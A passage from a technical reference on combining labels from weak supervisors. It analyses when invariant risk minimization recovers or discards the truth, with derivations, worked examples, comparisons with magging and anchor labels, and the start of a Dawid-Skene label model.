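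This complicates the mapping from "spurious feature" to "supervisor error". In IRM's usual examples, a spurious feature doesn't cause the label, and its relation to the label changes between environments. With supervisors, a feature can have one of these properties without the other. Length does cause the biased rater's labels, and its relation to the labels changes only if the supervisors reward length to different degrees. The truth also causes the labels, and its relation to them can change too if some supervisors track it more closely than others.

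IRM's training objective depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels in each environment, so it can respond to changes in that distribution but cannot detect the direction of causation. Kamath and colleagues describe Colored MNIST with the label generating the digit's class, then note that choosing the image first and flipping the label afterward is equivalent. An error feature that supervisors weight differently can therefore fail the invariance condition just as a green background does, even though it is a cause of the label. The analogy with IRM holds for such features, but only on statistical grounds. It fails for an error feature that every supervisor weights equally. If the supervisors differ in how closely they track the truth, IRM treats the truth as the spurious feature.

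### Real-valued scores

For numerical scores, random error leaves each supervisor's averages unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether the truth is invariant. Neither do systematic errors that are unrelated to quality. In the earlier table of four answers, length and citations are equally common at both true scores, so the truth is invariant once the developer subtracts each supervisor's average.

That balance fails if better answers tend to be longer. Suppose three quarters of the answers worth 7 are long but only a quarter of those worth 3, while citations remain evenly spread. Supervisor 1, who adds two points for length, now averages 8.5 on the better answers and 3.5 on the worse ones. Supervisor 2, who adds one point for a citation, averages 7.5 and 3.5. After centering, supervisor 1's averages are $\pm 2.5$ and supervisor 2's are $\pm 2$, so the truth fails the invariance condition because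 supervisor 1's length bonus widens the gap between better and worse answers. This is probably common, since raters are most likely to learn to reward length where longer answers usually are better.

An error can also depend on the truth directly. A supervisor who notices only half of the difference between a good answer and a bad one might score them 6 and 4 instead of 7 and 3. After centering, that supervisor's average scores are $\pm 1$, compared with $\pm 2$ for one who sees the whole difference. The relationship between the truth and the scores therefore varies across supervisors because of their skill, even when length and citations have no effect. Weak supervisors presumably differ in this way more often than not.

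### Binary labels require equal confusion matrices

For yes-or-no labels the condition is stricter. Code the truth and the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let

$$\alpha_e = P(Y^e = +1 \mid t = +1), \qquad \beta_e = P(Y^e = -1 \mid t = -1)$$

be the probabilities that supervisor $e$ labels a positive item and a negative item correctly. These two numbers determine the supervisor's confusion matrix, the table of probabilities of each label for each true label. The average labels given the truth are

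$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid t = +1] = \alpha_e - (1 - \alpha_e) = 2\alpha_e - 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid t = -1] = (1 - \beta_e) - \beta_e = 1 - 2\beta_e.$$

If both kinds of item occur, these averages are equal across supervisors only when all the $\alpha_e$ are equal and all the $\beta_e$ are equal. The truth is therefore an invariant representation if and only if every supervisor has the same confusion matrix. The same holds for more than two classes. If the label is a one-hot vector, its average given the true class is that class's row of the confusion matrix, so each row must be the same for every supervisor.

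IRM can reject the truth even when supervisors make purely random errors, which favor neither answer and can't be predicted from any feature of the input. For example, one supervisor might be right 90% of the time and another 70%, with labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$. On positive items, the first supervisor's labels average $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the second's average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. On negative items, they average $-0.8$ and $-0.4$. IRM rejects the truth here because the average label for the same true answer differs between supervisors.

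The truth matches the label more often in one environment (90%) than in the other (70%), as the background does in the cow example, and the data IRM uses doesn't show which feature is the background and which is the truth. The best single prediction from the truth is $\pm 0.6$. For this prediction, the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are $2(0.36 - 0.48) = -0.24$ and $2(0.36 - 0.24) = 0.24$, so the penalty is 0.0576 per supervisor, about three times that of the color rule. ERM doesn't have this problem because, with a flexible enough student and plenty of data, it settles on $\pm 0.6$, which has the correct sign on every item.

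Supervisors with the same overall accuracy can have different confusion matrices. For example, a lenient supervisor might be right on 90% of positive items and 70% of negative ones, while a strict supervisor is right on 70% of positive items and 90% of negative ones. If half the items are positive, both are right 80% of the time, but their average labels on positive items are 0.8 and 0.4. Centering fixes this case. The lenient supervisor's overall average is 0.2 and the strict one's is $-0.2$, and subtracting these gives both supervisors an average label of $0.6$ on positive items and $-0.6$ on negative ones. In general, when the inputs are common to all supervisors, the only requirement after centering is that $\alpha_e + \beta_e$ be the same for every supervisor.

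The supervisors who are right 90% and 70% of the time fail even this weaker requirement, because their sums are 1.8 and 1.4. Dividing the first supervisor's labels by 0.8 and the second's by 0.4 would make the truth invariant, but the developer would have to know the error rates first. Methods that fit a separate error model for each supervisor try to estimate these rates. The rates are likely to differ when the supervisors are language models of different sizes, or a mixture of experts and crowd workers.

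### Why the allowance for noise does not cover binary labels

Definition 7 allows noisier labels only if their average stays the same. This is possible for a numerical score but not for a label that is always $+1$ or $-1$, because such a label's average $m$ determines its variance, $1 - m^2$. On positive items, the labels from the supervisor who is right 90% of the time have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, while those from the supervisor who is right 70% of the time have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84.

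The underlying reason is that the true label determines the direction of a mistake about a binary label. A mistake lowers the label from $+1$ to $-1$ on a positive item and raises it from $-1$ to $+1$ on a negative one, so even a random error depends on the truth. Kamath and colleagues make a related observation that their simplified, two-bit version of Colored MNIST does not fit the assumptions of Theorem 9, because flipping signs is not a form of independent additive noise.

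Colored MNIST nevertheless has an invariant predictor, because Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels in every environment. Kamath and colleagues study the two-bit version at flip rates of 25%, where the invariant predictor outputs $\pm 0.5$, and 10%, where it outputs $\pm 0.8$. Each experiment uses the same flip rate in all its environments. If one experiment combined a 25% environment with a 10% environment, the digit would no longer be an invariant feature.

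Ratings on a bounded scale fall between these cases. Suppose a rater usually gives the correct score but occasionally picks a number from 1 to 5 at random. Answers worth 5 then average 4.8 if this happens on 10% of answers, and 4.4 if it happens on 30%. Carelessness pulls average scores toward the middle of the scale, so raters who differ in carelessness also violate the condition, though less severely than with binary labels. Judgments about which of two answers is better are binary, so the stricter result applies to them.

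Some binary supervisors do satisfy the condition while making different mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of all items are long and a fifth contain jargon, independently of each other and of the truth. Supervisor 1 mislabels every long item, and supervisor 2 mislabels every item with jargon. Each is right on 80% of positive items and 80% of negative items, so the labels from each average $0.6$ on positive items and $-0.6$ on negative ones, and the truth is invariant. Adding length to the representation breaks the invariance, because on long positive items supervisor 1's labels average $-1$ and supervisor 2's average $0.6$. The proposal needs this situation, but even here IRM is not guaranteed to select the truth. The truth combined with a count of each item's error features is also invariant, and it fits the labels better, as in the earlier example of length and citations.

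### Errors that every supervisor shares

Invariance can also fail in the opposite direction, by accepting an error. Split each supervisor's error into a shared error $s$, which all supervisors have in common, and a remainder $d_e$ of their own:

$$g_e(x) = t(x) + s(x) + d_e(x).$$

The invariance condition depends only on disagreements, so $s$ drops out of it. If the individual errors $d_e$ were zero, the function $t + s$ would be as invariant as $t$.

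Suppose that half of all answers sound confident, that confidence is unrelated to quality, and that every supervisor adds one point for a confident tone. A representation containing both the true score $t$ and the tone is invariant, because the average label is $t + 1$ for confident answers and $t$ for the others, for every supervisor. The true score alone is also invariant, but the best predictor that uses only it is $t + 0.5$. This misses every average label by half a point and so adds 0.25 to the squared error, which the predictor that also uses tone avoids. IRM selects the invariant representation with the lower loss. In the cow example this rules out a useless constant representation, but here it rules out the true score alone and selects the representation that includes the supervisors' shared error.

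Adding ten more supervisors who also favor confident answers would not expose the error, but adding one who ignores tone would, because that supervisor's labels would differ from the others' in a way that depends on how confident the answer sounds.

In theory, this works even when the supervisors disagree only slightly. Suppose supervisor 1 adds 1 point for confidence and supervisor 2 adds 0.9, and the developer centers both sets of scores. Exact IRM must then remove tone from the representation altogether, although nine tenths of the error is common to both supervisors, whereas ERM would learn to add 0.95 points. This advantage is hard to obtain in practice. The predictor that adds 0.95 points has an IRMv1 penalty of less than 0.0006 per supervisor, so the truth achieves a lower IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 400. The penalty also comes from a derivative of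 about 0.024, which is hard to estimate. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each label scatters by 1 point, the sampling error in that derivative is at least as large as the derivative until a supervisor has labeled about 30,000 answers. A developer who already suspects tone can do far better by subtracting one supervisor's labels from the other's and comparing confident answers with the rest. If the supervisors' scatter is independent, the sampling error in that comparison falls to 0.1, the size of the difference, at 800 answers.

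Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of one dataset do not make diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Supervisors that make mostly the same errors come close to this. Language models trained on much the same text may have learned the same misconceptions, and human raters who follow the same guidelines may apply the same wrong rule. Shared error may also be largest on the problems that motivate weak-to-strong training. If no supervisor can follow a million lines of code, all of them may approve a program that only looks competent, and their labels would agree for a reason unrelated to whether it works.

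### Agreement between independent models in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference from agreement to truth. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) observes that every mathematical model of a population rests on artificial assumptions, and recommends treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a common biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extends the idea to senses, instruments and experiments, and calls a result robust if it is invariant across independent ways of reaching it. If each of $m$ independent methods fails with probability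 $p$, all of them fail with probability $p^m$. Similar arithmetic applies to the supervisors who are right 90% and 70% of the time. If they err independently, they are both right on 63% of items and both wrong on 3%, so when they agree they are right about 95% of the time. Agreement on individual items is therefore good evidence of the truth in the same example where IRM rejects the truth, and the philosophical argument supports trusting such agreement more directly than it supports IRM.

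The argument depends on the independence of the methods, and Wimsatt warns of an "illusory robustness" when scientists wrongly presume it. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised a more general objection, which Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, summarizes as the charge that robustness is a nonempirical form of confirmation. According to Levins (1993), *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, they argue that if all the models in a set are false, their agreement on a result does not make it true. Levins replies by separating the core that the models share from the parts that vary. Agreement across many varying parts shows that the result follows from the core, but it supports the result itself only if there is also reason to believe the core, and for that he relies on observation. Weak supervisors share errors as well as the truth,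 so a developer needs outside evidence to tell the two apart, such as a set of answers verified by other means.

### IRM's terms and the types of supervisor error

The table below assumes that the supervisors share the same inputs. Every row except the one on binary labels is about numerical scores and assumes that the developer has subtracted each supervisor's average from its scores.

| Supervisor error | Nearest term in IRM | Is the truth invariant? | Does invariance exclude the error? |
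|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in unbounded numerical scores | Label noise, whose variance may change | Yes | No need: the error averages to zero |
| Random, in binary labels | None: the error changes the average label given its causes | Only if all supervisors have the same confusion matrix | No, and unequal error rates exclude the truth |
| Differing between supervisors, such as a taste for length in one and for citations in another | Spurious feature, except that it causes the label | Yes, if the error features are unrelated to the truth | Yes, with enough sufficiently different supervisors |
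| Shared by all supervisors | A cause of the label that acts alike in every environment | Yes, but so is the truth plus the shared error | No |
| Dependent on the truth, such as scoring good and bad answers too much alike | A change in how the label depends on its causes, which valid environments rule out | Only if the dependence is the same for all supervisors | No, and if the dependence differs, IRM treats the truth as spurious |

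## Theory: the predictor that invariance selects, derived with worked examples

Several predictors can pass the invariance test, and IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss. The derivation below shows exactly which predictor scalar IRM selects when the loss is squared error and the environments share the same inputs. Scalar IRM is the version that Kamath and colleagues analyze, in which the final predictor $w$ is a single number. IRMv1 approximates it by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The derivation and Examples A, B and C are original to this reference.

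### The shortest combination of supervisors

We can treat functions of the input as vectors, with inner product $\langle a, b\rangle = \mathbb{E}[a(X)\,b(X)]$ and squared length $\|a\|^2 = \langle a, a\rangle$. Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, which for centered functions means they are uncorrelated. The squared distance $\|v - t\|^2$ between a predictor $v$ and the truth $t$ is the predictor's mean squared error.

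Scalar IRM admits a predictor $v$ only if its IRMv1 penalty is zero for every supervisor. For squared error this means, as before, that

$$\|v\|^2 = \langle v, g_e\rangle \quad \text{for every supervisor } e,$$

so $v$ must be orthogonal to every disagreement $g_e - g_1$. This is a special case of Theorem 4 in Arjovsky and colleagues, by which a linear predictor is invariant exactly when it is orthogonal to the gradient of each environment's loss at that predictor.

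The constraint also simplifies the loss. For supervisor $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(v - Y^e)^2] = \|v\|^2 - 2\langle v, g_e\rangle + \mathbb{E}[(Y^e)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y^e)^2] - \|v\|^2.$$

Among the admissible predictors, the one with the lowest loss is therefore the longest.

To find it, consider all weighted sums $g_w = \sum_e w_e g_e$ whose weights add to 1, with negative weights allowed. These sums form the affine hull of the supervisors. For two supervisors the hull is the infinite line through $g_1$ and $g_2$, and for three it is usually a plane. Let $v^*$ be the point of the hull nearest to zero. The line from zero to $v^*$ meets the hull at a right angle, so $v^*$ is orthogonal to every disagreement. Each $g_e$ equals $v^*$ plus some weighted sum of disagreements, so $\langle v^*, g_e\rangle = \|v^*\|^2$ and $v^*$ satisfies the constraint. For any other admissible $v$,

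$$\|v\|^2 = \langle v, g_e\rangle = \langle v, v^*\rangle \le \|v\|\,\|v^*\|,$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence $v$ cannot be longer than $v^*$, and it can be equally long only if it is $v^*$. Scalar IRM selects $v^*$, the smallest-norm point of the affine hull.

So however large and nonlinear the student is, in this setting the invariance constraint amounts to a rule for weighting labels. ERM is also a rule of this kind. With equal amounts of data from each supervisor and a flexible enough student, it returns the plain average of the $g_e$, which lies in the same hull. The two methods differ only in their weights, and for two supervisors with $d = g_2 - g_1$ the IRM weight on supervisor 2 is

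$$w_2 = -\frac{\langle g_1, d\rangle}{\|d\|^2}, \qquad w_1 = 1 - w_2.$$

A developer could compute these weights from the labels and then train the student on the combined labels without a penalty. But the formula uses average judgments, so the developer must first remove the random noise in individual labels, for instance by fitting a separate model to each supervisor's labels.

Common inputs also simplify the optimization. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for linear predictors and squared error, each environment's constraint describes an ellipsoid. The intersection of these ellipsoids can fall into several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the useless predictor $v = 0$. With common inputs the admissible predictors form a single sphere that has 0 and $v^*$ at opposite ends, and the loss falls steadily from one end to the other. (If only one direction is orthogonal to the disagreements,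 the sphere shrinks to those two points.)

### When the shortest combination has the lowest error

Nothing in the definition of $v^*$ refers to the truth. The developer would like the combination nearest to $t$, and IRM returns the one nearest to zero. Because the weights add to 1, every combination contains the truth exactly once, $g_w = t + b_w$ with $b_w = \sum_e w_e b_e$, and its squared length is

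$$\|g_w\|^2 = \|t\|^2 + 2\langle t, b_w\rangle + \|b_w\|^2.$$

If every supervisor's error has the same inner product with the truth, the middle term is the same for all weights. Minimizing the length of the combination then also minimizes its squared error, $\|b_w\|^2$, so IRM finds the lowest-error combination without using any correct labels.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Let $t_D$ be the part of the truth that lies along the disagreements, meaning the best approximation to $t$ by a weighted sum of them. Moving the target from zero to $t$ shifts the nearest point of the hull by $t_D$, so

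$$\text{lowest-error combination} = v^* + t_D.$$

IRM removes everything the supervisors disagree about, including $t_D$, the part of the truth that lies along their disagreements. Removing $t_D$ increases the squared error by exactly $\|t_D\|^2$, which is zero only if the truth is orthogonal to every disagreement.

For binary labels coded $+1$ and $-1$, $\langle t, g_e\rangle$ is the probability that supervisor $e$ is right minus the probability that it is wrong. The condition therefore means that all supervisors are equally accurate. This is a weaker requirement than equal confusion matrices, which are necessary for the truth to be invariant, but it still fails when supervisors differ in skill.

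The rule can fail badly, as it does for two supervisors from the previous section that are right 90% and 70% of the time, with purely random errors. Their average labels are $0.8t$ and $0.4t$. The line through these two points passes through zero, at weights of $-1$ and $2$, so scalar IRM returns the constant zero, even though training on either supervisor's labels alone would have produced a good predictor.

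### Example A: the supervisors disagree only about an error

The three examples use independent features $T$, $L$ and $M$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. $T$ is the truth, $L$ is an irrelevant property such as whether an answer is long, and $M is another irrelevant property. In each example, the developer reads the sign of the student's output as the student's verdict.

Let the two supervisors give the scores

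$$g_1 = T + 1.2L, \qquad g_2 = T + 2L.$$

Length outweighs the truth in both scores, so the sign of each always follows $L$ and is right half the time. Averaging the scores gives $T + 1.6L$, which has the same problem. So does every other combination with nonnegative weights, because the coefficient of $L$ never drops below 1.2.

The disagreement is $d = 0.8L$. With $\langle g_1, d\rangle = 0.96$ and $\|d\|^2 = 0.64$, the IRM weights are $w_2 = -1.5$ and $w_1 = 2.5$, and the combination is

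$$2.5\,(T + 1.2L) - 1.5\,(T + 2L) = T.$$

IRM recovers the truth exactly from two supervisors who are no better than a coin flip. Supervisor 2 relies on length more than supervisor 1 does, and IRM extrapolates from supervisor 2 past supervisor 1 to a rater who ignores length.

IRMv1 reaches this result only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. At $\lambda = 100$ its minimum is at about $1.04T + 0.02L$, which is close enough for most purposes.

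### Example B: a second error that both supervisors share

Now both supervisors also reward $M$, and by the same amount:

$$g_1 = T + 1.2L + 1.5M, \qquad g_2 = T + 2L + 1.5M.$$

The disagreement is still $0.8L$ and the weights are still 2.5 and $-1.5$, so IRM returns $T + 1.5M$. This always has the same sign as $M$ and is right half the time. Each supervisor's error is still uncorrelated with the truth, so this has the lowest squared error of any available combination. Weights that add to 1 cannot remove an error that all the supervisors share.

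ERM learns the average, $T + 1.6L + 1.5M$. Its sign is wrong only when $L$ and $M$ both have the opposite sign to $T$, so it is right 75% of the time. IRM removes $L$, which lowers the squared error from 4.81 to 2.25 but also lowers the accuracy from 75% to 50%. Under ERM, $L$ and $M$ often nearly cancel, and $T$ then determines the sign. Without $L$, the sign is always that of $M$. A developer who uses the student's output as a score would see an improvement, but one who uses it to accept or reject answers would find it no better than chance.

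### Example C: the supervisors differ in skill

In the last example the labels are binary. Supervisor 1 copies $T$ with probability 0.8 and otherwise copies $L$. Supervisor 2 copies $T$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise copies $L$. Their average labels are

$$g_1 = 0.8T + 0.2L, \qquad g_2 = 0.6T + 0.4L,$$

and because $L$ matches $T$ half the time by chance, they are right on 90% and 80% of items. These are good supervisors by any ordinary standard. The average, $0.7T + 0.3L$, has the sign of $T$ on every input, so ERM produces a student that is always right.

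The disagreement is $d = 0.2(L - T)$, with $\langle g_1, d\rangle = -0.12$ and $\|d\|^2 = 0.08$. The IRM weights are therefore $w_2 = 1.5$ and $w_1 = -0.5$, which gives

$$-0.5\,(0.8T + 0.2L) + 1.5\,(0.6T + 0.4L) = \tfrac{1}{2}(T + L).$$

This is zero whenever $T$ and $L$ differ, so the student favors neither label on half of all inputs. IRM has put a negative weight on the better supervisor, and the student's squared error is 0.5, higher than that of the average (0.18) or of either supervisor alone (0.08 and 0.32).

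Weights of 2 and $-1$ would recover the truth, since $2(0.8T + 0.2L) - (0.6T + 0.4L) = T$. This combination lies on the same line as IRM's solution, but in the other direction. IRM extrapolates toward the shortest combination, which happens to be toward the truth in Example A. In Example C, moving from supervisor 1 to supervisor 2 reduces the coefficient of $T$ and raises that of $L$ by the same amount, so the combination is shortest when the two coefficients are equal. The formula for the loss gives the same answer, since $t_D = (T - L)/2$ and adding it to $(T + L)/2$ gives $T$.

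Adding supervisors can make the result worse. Suppose a third supervisor copies $T$ half the time and otherwise guesses at random, so it is right on 75% of items and its average label is $0.5T$. The weights $-2$, $1$ and $2$ on the three supervisors add to 1, and the weighted sum of their average labels is zero on every input, so scalar IRM returns zero everywhere.

In all three examples, the disagreement averages to zero at every value of the selected predictor, so the full invariance condition also holds. Exact IRM would therefore make the same choices, so neither the success in A nor the failures in B and C are due to the difference between IRM and IRMv1.

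### Restricting the weights to be nonnegative

*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014), an older statistical method, differs from scalar IRM in one restriction. It looks for effects common to all groups in data where the same inputs affect the outcome differently from group to group. It fits a regression to each group and combines the fits with nonnegative weights that add to 1, chosen to make the vector of combined predictions as short as possible. The idea is that an effect present in every group remains after any such averaging, while effects that differ in sign can cancel.

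*Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) proves that the coefficient vector that maximizes the explained variance in the worst group is the point of the convex hull closest to zero, so it is zero if the hull contains zero. This is the convex counterpart of the derivation above. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) defines a related quantity for regressions whose coefficients drift over time, the time-invariant parameter that predicts best.

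With common inputs, scalar IRM makes the student explain the same amount of variance in every supervisor's labels, exactly $\|v^*\|^2$. Bühlmann and Meinshausen's rule guarantees at least the squared norm of the predictor it selects, and lets the student explain some supervisors better than others. The table applies both rules and the plain average to the three examples. Each cell gives the predictor, how often its sign is right, and its squared error against the truth.

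| Example | Average (ERM) | Shortest, nonnegative weights | Shortest, any weights (scalar IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $T + 1.6L$; 50%; 2.56 | $T + 1.2L$; 50%; 1.44 | $T$; 100%; 0 |
| B | $T + 1.6L + 1.5M$; 75%; 4.81 | $T + 1.2L + 1.5M$; 75%; 3.69 | $T + 1.5M$; 50%; 2.25 |
| C | $0.7T + 0.3L$; 100%; 0.18 | $0.6T + 0.4L$; 100%; 0.32 | $(T + L)/2$; right on half, undecided on half; 0.50 |

In each of these examples, the nonnegative rule picks the supervisor with the shorter average label. In C that is the weaker one, but the student can still be no worse than that supervisor. With negative weights, the student can be worse than both supervisors, but IRM succeeds in A only because it allows them.

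Arjovsky and colleagues present extrapolation as IRM's advantage over robust learning, which minimizes the worst loss over environments after subtracting a baseline for each. They prove that robust learning amounts to minimizing a weighted sum of the environments' losses with nonnegative weights. It therefore generalizes only to interpolations of the training environments, while IRM can extrapolate beyond them. When the environments are supervisors, IRM literally extrapolates beyond the supervisors, and a developer has to know that it does so in the right direction.

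In Bühlmann and Meinshausen's estimator, a new group can only leave the estimate unchanged or move it closer to zero. They count this as a strength, since an outlying group cannot move the estimate to an arbitrary value. Scalar IRM has the same property, because a new supervisor can only enlarge the hull. Whether this is a strength here depends on what the new supervisor disagrees about. If every disagreement is orthogonal to the truth, then $\langle v^*, t\rangle$ stays fixed as supervisors are added, and the predictor can shrink only by losing error. If the new supervisor is more or less skilled than the others, the predictor's component along the truth can shrink too, as it did with the third supervisor in Example C.

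### Why labels alone cannot determine the weights

Choosing the weights 2 and $-1$ in Example C requires knowing that $T$ is the truth. Suppose instead that $L$ were the truth and $T$ the distraction. The supervisors would give the same labels and be right on 60% and 70% of items, still better than chance, but the weights that recover the truth would be $-3$ and $4$. IRM's weights of $-0.5$ and $1.5$ are exactly halfway between the two solutions.

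Li and Cai prove a general result of this kind. In their setup a developer picks weights that add to 1, trains one student on the weighted labels, and wants the student's squared error against the truth to be as low as possible. The developer has unlimited inputs with every supervisor's label on each, and no correct labels. Adding any function $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all of this data unchanged, since

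$$g_e = t + b_e = (t + h) + (b_e - h).$$

Comparing supervisors does not help, because $h$ cancels from the difference between any two errors. We can use their disagreements to determine how each supervisor's error differs from the average error $\bar b$, but not to determine $\bar b$ itself.

One might hope that an error common to all the supervisors would at least leave their ranking alone. It does not. Let $d_e = g_e - \bar g$ be supervisor $e$'s departure from the average label $\bar g$. The squared error of a weighted combination is then

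$$\|b_w\|^2 = \Big\|\sum_e w_e d_e\Big\|^2 + 2\sum_e w_e \langle d_e, \bar b\rangle + \|\bar b\|^2.$$

The developer can compute the first term, and the last term is the same for all weights. But the middle term depends on both the weights and the unknown average error, so it can move the best choice anywhere along the hull.

Li and Cai's main example has two supervisors and three independent $\pm 1$ features, here called $U$, $Z$ and $H$. The student can express $U$ and $Z$ but not $H$. The supervisors' scores are

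$$g_1 = 2U + Z + H, \qquad g_2 = -2U + Z - H,$$

and the truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}U + H$ in one world and $-\tfrac{1}{2}U - H$ in the other. A student trained with weight $a$ on supervisor 1 learns $(4a - 2)U + Z$. The best weights are $(5/8, 3/8)$ in the first world and $(3/8, 5/8)$ in the second, and either choice gives the student a squared error of 2 in its own world and 3 in the other. Equal weights give 2.25 in both. No method without correct labels can guarantee less, whatever else it does with the data.

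Whether training a student on a given supervisor reduces the squared error also depends on which of the two worlds holds. In the first world, training on supervisor 1 raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25, and training on supervisor 2 lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25. In the second world, the results for the two supervisors are swapped.

In this example, ERM and scalar IRM both return $Z$, the only component the supervisors share. $Z$ is unrelated to the truth in either world.

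In each world, one of the two supervisors is negatively correlated with the truth, and a developer would probably notice such a bad rater. Example C avoids this problem because both of its supervisors beat chance whichever feature is the truth. Li and Cai also give a version in which each supervisor is the best possible fit to the truth from a single feature of its own, and both have a squared error of 5 in both worlds. If weights must be nonnegative, the student should still learn from supervisor 1 alone in one world and from supervisor 2 alone in the other. Telling the developer how accurate each supervisor is would therefore not settle the choice.

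A more capable student does not reveal the best weights either. Li and Cai show that a student that can express the truth exactly and fits its labels by least squares is never worse than those labels. But when the truth in their first example is changed to $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}U$, the best weights are still $(5/8, 3/8)$ in one world and $(3/8, 5/8)$ in the other.

For a given student, let $s_e$ be what it learns from supervisor $e$ alone, and let $s_w = \sum_e w_e s_e$. Li and Cai express the difference in squared error between two choices of weights, $w$ and $w'$, as

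$$\|s_w\|^2 - \|s_{w'}\|^2 - 2\langle t,\; s_w - s_{w'}\rangle.$$

Only the last term involves the truth. Scalar IRM minimizes $\|s_w\|^2$, as a developer would if they assumed this term was zero for all weights. Using IRM therefore amounts to guessing, without information about the truth, that it is orthogonal to every disagreement. This guess is correct in Examples A and B but wrong in C.

These results concern the worst case over possible truths, but a real student has knowledge from pretraining. If it represents validity more readily than length, it may learn $T$ in Example C even though the labels do not favor $T$. This would result from the student's existing representations, and an invariance penalty would contribute nothing to it.

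### The linearity assumption

Li and Cai's formulas assume squared loss and a linear learner, meaning that the learner's output on a weighted sum of label sets is the same weighted sum of its outputs on each set. Training on a mixture of supervisors is then equivalent to training a student on each one and mixing the students with the same weights. Linear learners include a linear or ridge-regression layer on top of a frozen representation, kernel ridge regression, and gradient descent from zero with a fixed stopping time. The equivalence requires the same learner and settings for every supervisor and every choice of weights.

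Finetuning all the weights of a language model isn't linear in the labels, and neither is retuning the regularization for each mixture, so the formulas apply to finetuning only where a linear approximation is accurate. The argument that the labels don't determine the truth doesn't depend on linearity, because any training procedure produces the same student from the same labels.

The derivation for scalar IRM assumes squared loss, common inputs, unlimited data and a constraint that holds exactly. It covers both a student that can represent any function and one restricted to a linear class and trained by least squares. In the linear case, IRM returns the shortest combination of the separately trained students $s_e$ rather than of the supervisors.

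### Errors that the student filters out

That last case matters because a student does not inherit every error. A least-squares student absorbs the part of each supervisor's error that it can express and drops the rest. If $\mathcal{P}b_w$ is the expressible part and $A$ is the error that would remain even with correct labels, Li and Cai's formula for the student's squared error is

$$A + \|\mathcal{P}b_w\|^2.$$

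In one of their examples, $A = 2$ and two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5. If the larger error lies entirely outside what the student can express and the smaller one entirely inside, students trained on the two supervisors have errors of 2 and 4, an average of 3. If the larger error lies inside and the smaller one outside, the students' errors are 10 and 2, an average of 6. The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, but the students outperform them on average only in the first.

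A supervisor's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much weight it should get. Suppose supervisor 1's error consists of one unit of a component the student can express and one unit of a component it cannot, while supervisor 2's error is two units of the second component. Supervisor 2 has twice the squared error, and giving it any positive weight makes the combined labels worse. Yet the student should learn from supervisor 2 alone, because it cannot express that supervisor's errors and so inherits none of them.

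Filtering helps ERM, but it can harm IRM. If the student in Example C could not represent $L$, it would learn $0.8T$ from one supervisor and $0.6T$ from the other. Their average, $0.7T$, is as good as before. But the two predictors now differ only in their coefficient on the truth, $T$, so the weights $-3$ and $4$ cancel them and scalar IRM returns zero. In Example A, the same filter would give both students exactly $T$, leaving IRM nothing to correct.

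### What a few clean labels add

The missing information is small. For $m$ supervisors the best weights depend on the truth only through its inner products with the differences between students, and at most $m - 1$ of these are independent. A developer can estimate each one by averaging the product of the correct label and the difference over a modest set of correctly labeled inputs. Li and Cai call these clean labels anchors. They show that the expected excess error from choosing weights this way is of order

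$$\frac{\sigma^2 (m - 1)}{n}$$

when the differences are independent, where $n$ is the number of clean labels and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their noise, and that in the worst case no method can improve on this rate. The cost depends on the number of supervisors and not on the number of parameters in the student. In simulations with 2, 4 and 8 unknown quantities, the excess error multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$ came to 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65.

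Clean labels supply an estimate of $t_D$ in the earlier formula, the truth that IRM discards. Example C has one unknown, $\langle T, g_2 - g_1\rangle = -0.2$. Dividing it by $\|d\|^2 = 0.08$ gives a correction of $-2.5$ to IRM's weight on supervisor 2, which moves that weight from $1.5$ to the ideal $-1$. If the clean labels are exact, estimating the correction from $n$ of them leaves an expected squared error of $0.5/n$. Seven labels are enough to do better than supervisor 1 alone, and with 50 the expected error is 0.01, compared with 0.18 for the average and 0.5 for IRM.

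With that many clean labels, the developer might consider discarding the weak supervisors and training on the clean labels alone. For Gaussian data, Li and Cai prove that using both is better than any method that uses only the clean labels, provided that these are few relative to the number of features that matter for the truth and that some combination of supervisors already captures most of it. With enough clean labels the advantage disappears. (All their experiments use synthetic data, so how often real supervisors satisfy these conditions is an open question.)

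The harder problem is getting clean labels for the right inputs. Li and Cai assume that the labeled inputs are a random sample of those on which the student will be judged, and they show that such a sample may miss rare kinds of input on which the supervisors' errors matter most. When nobody can label the hardest inputs correctly, a developer has to estimate the weights on easier ones, and those weights apply to the hardest inputs only if the supervisors err in the same way on both.

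## Label models: one truth with a separate error model for each supervisor

IRM failed in Example C because it requires one final predictor to be optimal for all supervisors, and the supervisors differed in skill. A label model drops that requirement. It assumes a single hidden truth behind all the labels and gives each supervisor its own error model, which describes how that supervisor's labels depend on the truth. These error models account for the differences in skill.

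### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard label model comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when the patient's true response is unavailable.

For yes-or-no labels, the model works as follows. Each item has a hidden true label $t$, which is $+1$ with probability $\pi$. As before, supervisor $e$ labels a positive item correctly with probability $\alpha_e$ and a negative one with probability $\beta_e$. Given the true label, the supervisors err independently:

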